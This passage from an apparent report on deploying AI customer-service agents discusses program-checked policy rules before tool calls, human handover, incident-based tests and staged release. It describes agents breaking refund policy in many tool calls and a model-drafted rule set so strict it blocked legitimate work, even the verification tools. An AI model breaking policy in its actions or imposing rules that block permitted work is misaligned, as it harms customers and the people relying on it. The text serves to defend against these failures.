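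A program can block tool calls that break a policy, instead of leaving the decision to the model as a prompt does. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) turned written company policies into rules that a program checks before each tool call. On τ²-bench, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks, without lowering task success. A similar system, *LEANGUARD* (2026), lowered task success from 86.5% to 82.2% overall, and by 11.9 points in retail.

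Bad rules can also stop an agent from working. In one draft that a language model wrote for Yu and colleagues, the rules required the agent to verify the customer before using any tool, including the verification tools. Their system automatically checks for such contradictions. It also applies the rules to past conversations in which the agent succeeded, to check whether the rules would have blocked legitimate work.

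The last safeguard is to hand the case to a person when retries run out, two records disagree or the refund exceeds a limit. The person needs to see what the agent has already done, or they may issue the refund again. If the shop handles 10,000 refund requests a day and hands over 2% of them, staff have 200 cases to review, which takes about 17 hours at five minutes each. None of these studies measured how many failures a handover prevents or how often staff approve a wrong refund.

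### Turning an incident into a test

AgentRobustBench shows how reported failures can become tests. Zhou and colleagues linked each of their 22 perturbations to a bug report or a published study. In one report, an agent copied a user's typo into a tool name, and the call to a nonexistent tool crashed the software. In another, two servers offered tools with the same name, and the program froze.

Suppose the refund agent pays a customer twice because the payment tool timed out after issuing the first refund. A developer could turn this into a repeatable test as follows:

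1. Save the conversation, the tool results, the state of the database and the versions of the model, prompt and tools. Remove personal details.
2. Build a simulated payment tool that issues the refund and then returns a timeout.
3. Define success as exactly one refund of $60 in the database and an accurate message to the customer.
4. Run the old agent repeatedly to confirm that the test reproduces the failure. If it fails 20% of the time, 20 runs have a 99% chance of showing the failure at least once.
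5. Fix the agent and run it again, with variations such as a timeout that occurs before the refund goes through. This variation catches an agent that now never retries.

Twenty successes after the fix are weak evidence, because they only rule out a failure rate above about 14% with 95% confidence. If the developer also uses the incident for training, some variations of it should stay out of the training data. The developer can then use the test to keep the bug from returning in a later version. How much the fix reduces failures in use depends on how often payments time out after going through. AgentRobustBench didn't measure whether tests based on incidents lead to fewer incidents.

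### What gradual release can detect

Releasing a new version to a small share of customers can reveal problems that no tester thought to simulate. Other problems may appear only as that share grows. An agent might work well with 5% of refund requests, but at 50% its calls could exceed the payment service's limit and time out. A company therefore needs to expand the release in several stages and monitor the agent at each one.

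Small releases are slow to reveal rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 conversations, a company needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance that it happens at least once. With 10,000 conversations a day, a 1% release takes 30 days to reach that number and a 10% release takes three. But a small release limits the damage while staff work out what is wrong. If that takes a week, a full release would have about 70 failures and a 1% release about one.

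Staff also have to be able to see the failure. Many companies rely on monitoring, but a duplicate refund produces no error message and may go unnoticed until an accountant checks the month's payments. A one-week trial would miss it unless the company checked daily that refunds paid matched refunds owed.

None of these studies measured how many agent failures gradual release prevents. A company would need an A/B test to find out whether a fix works, because otherwise a week with fewer payment outages could make the new agent look better than it is.
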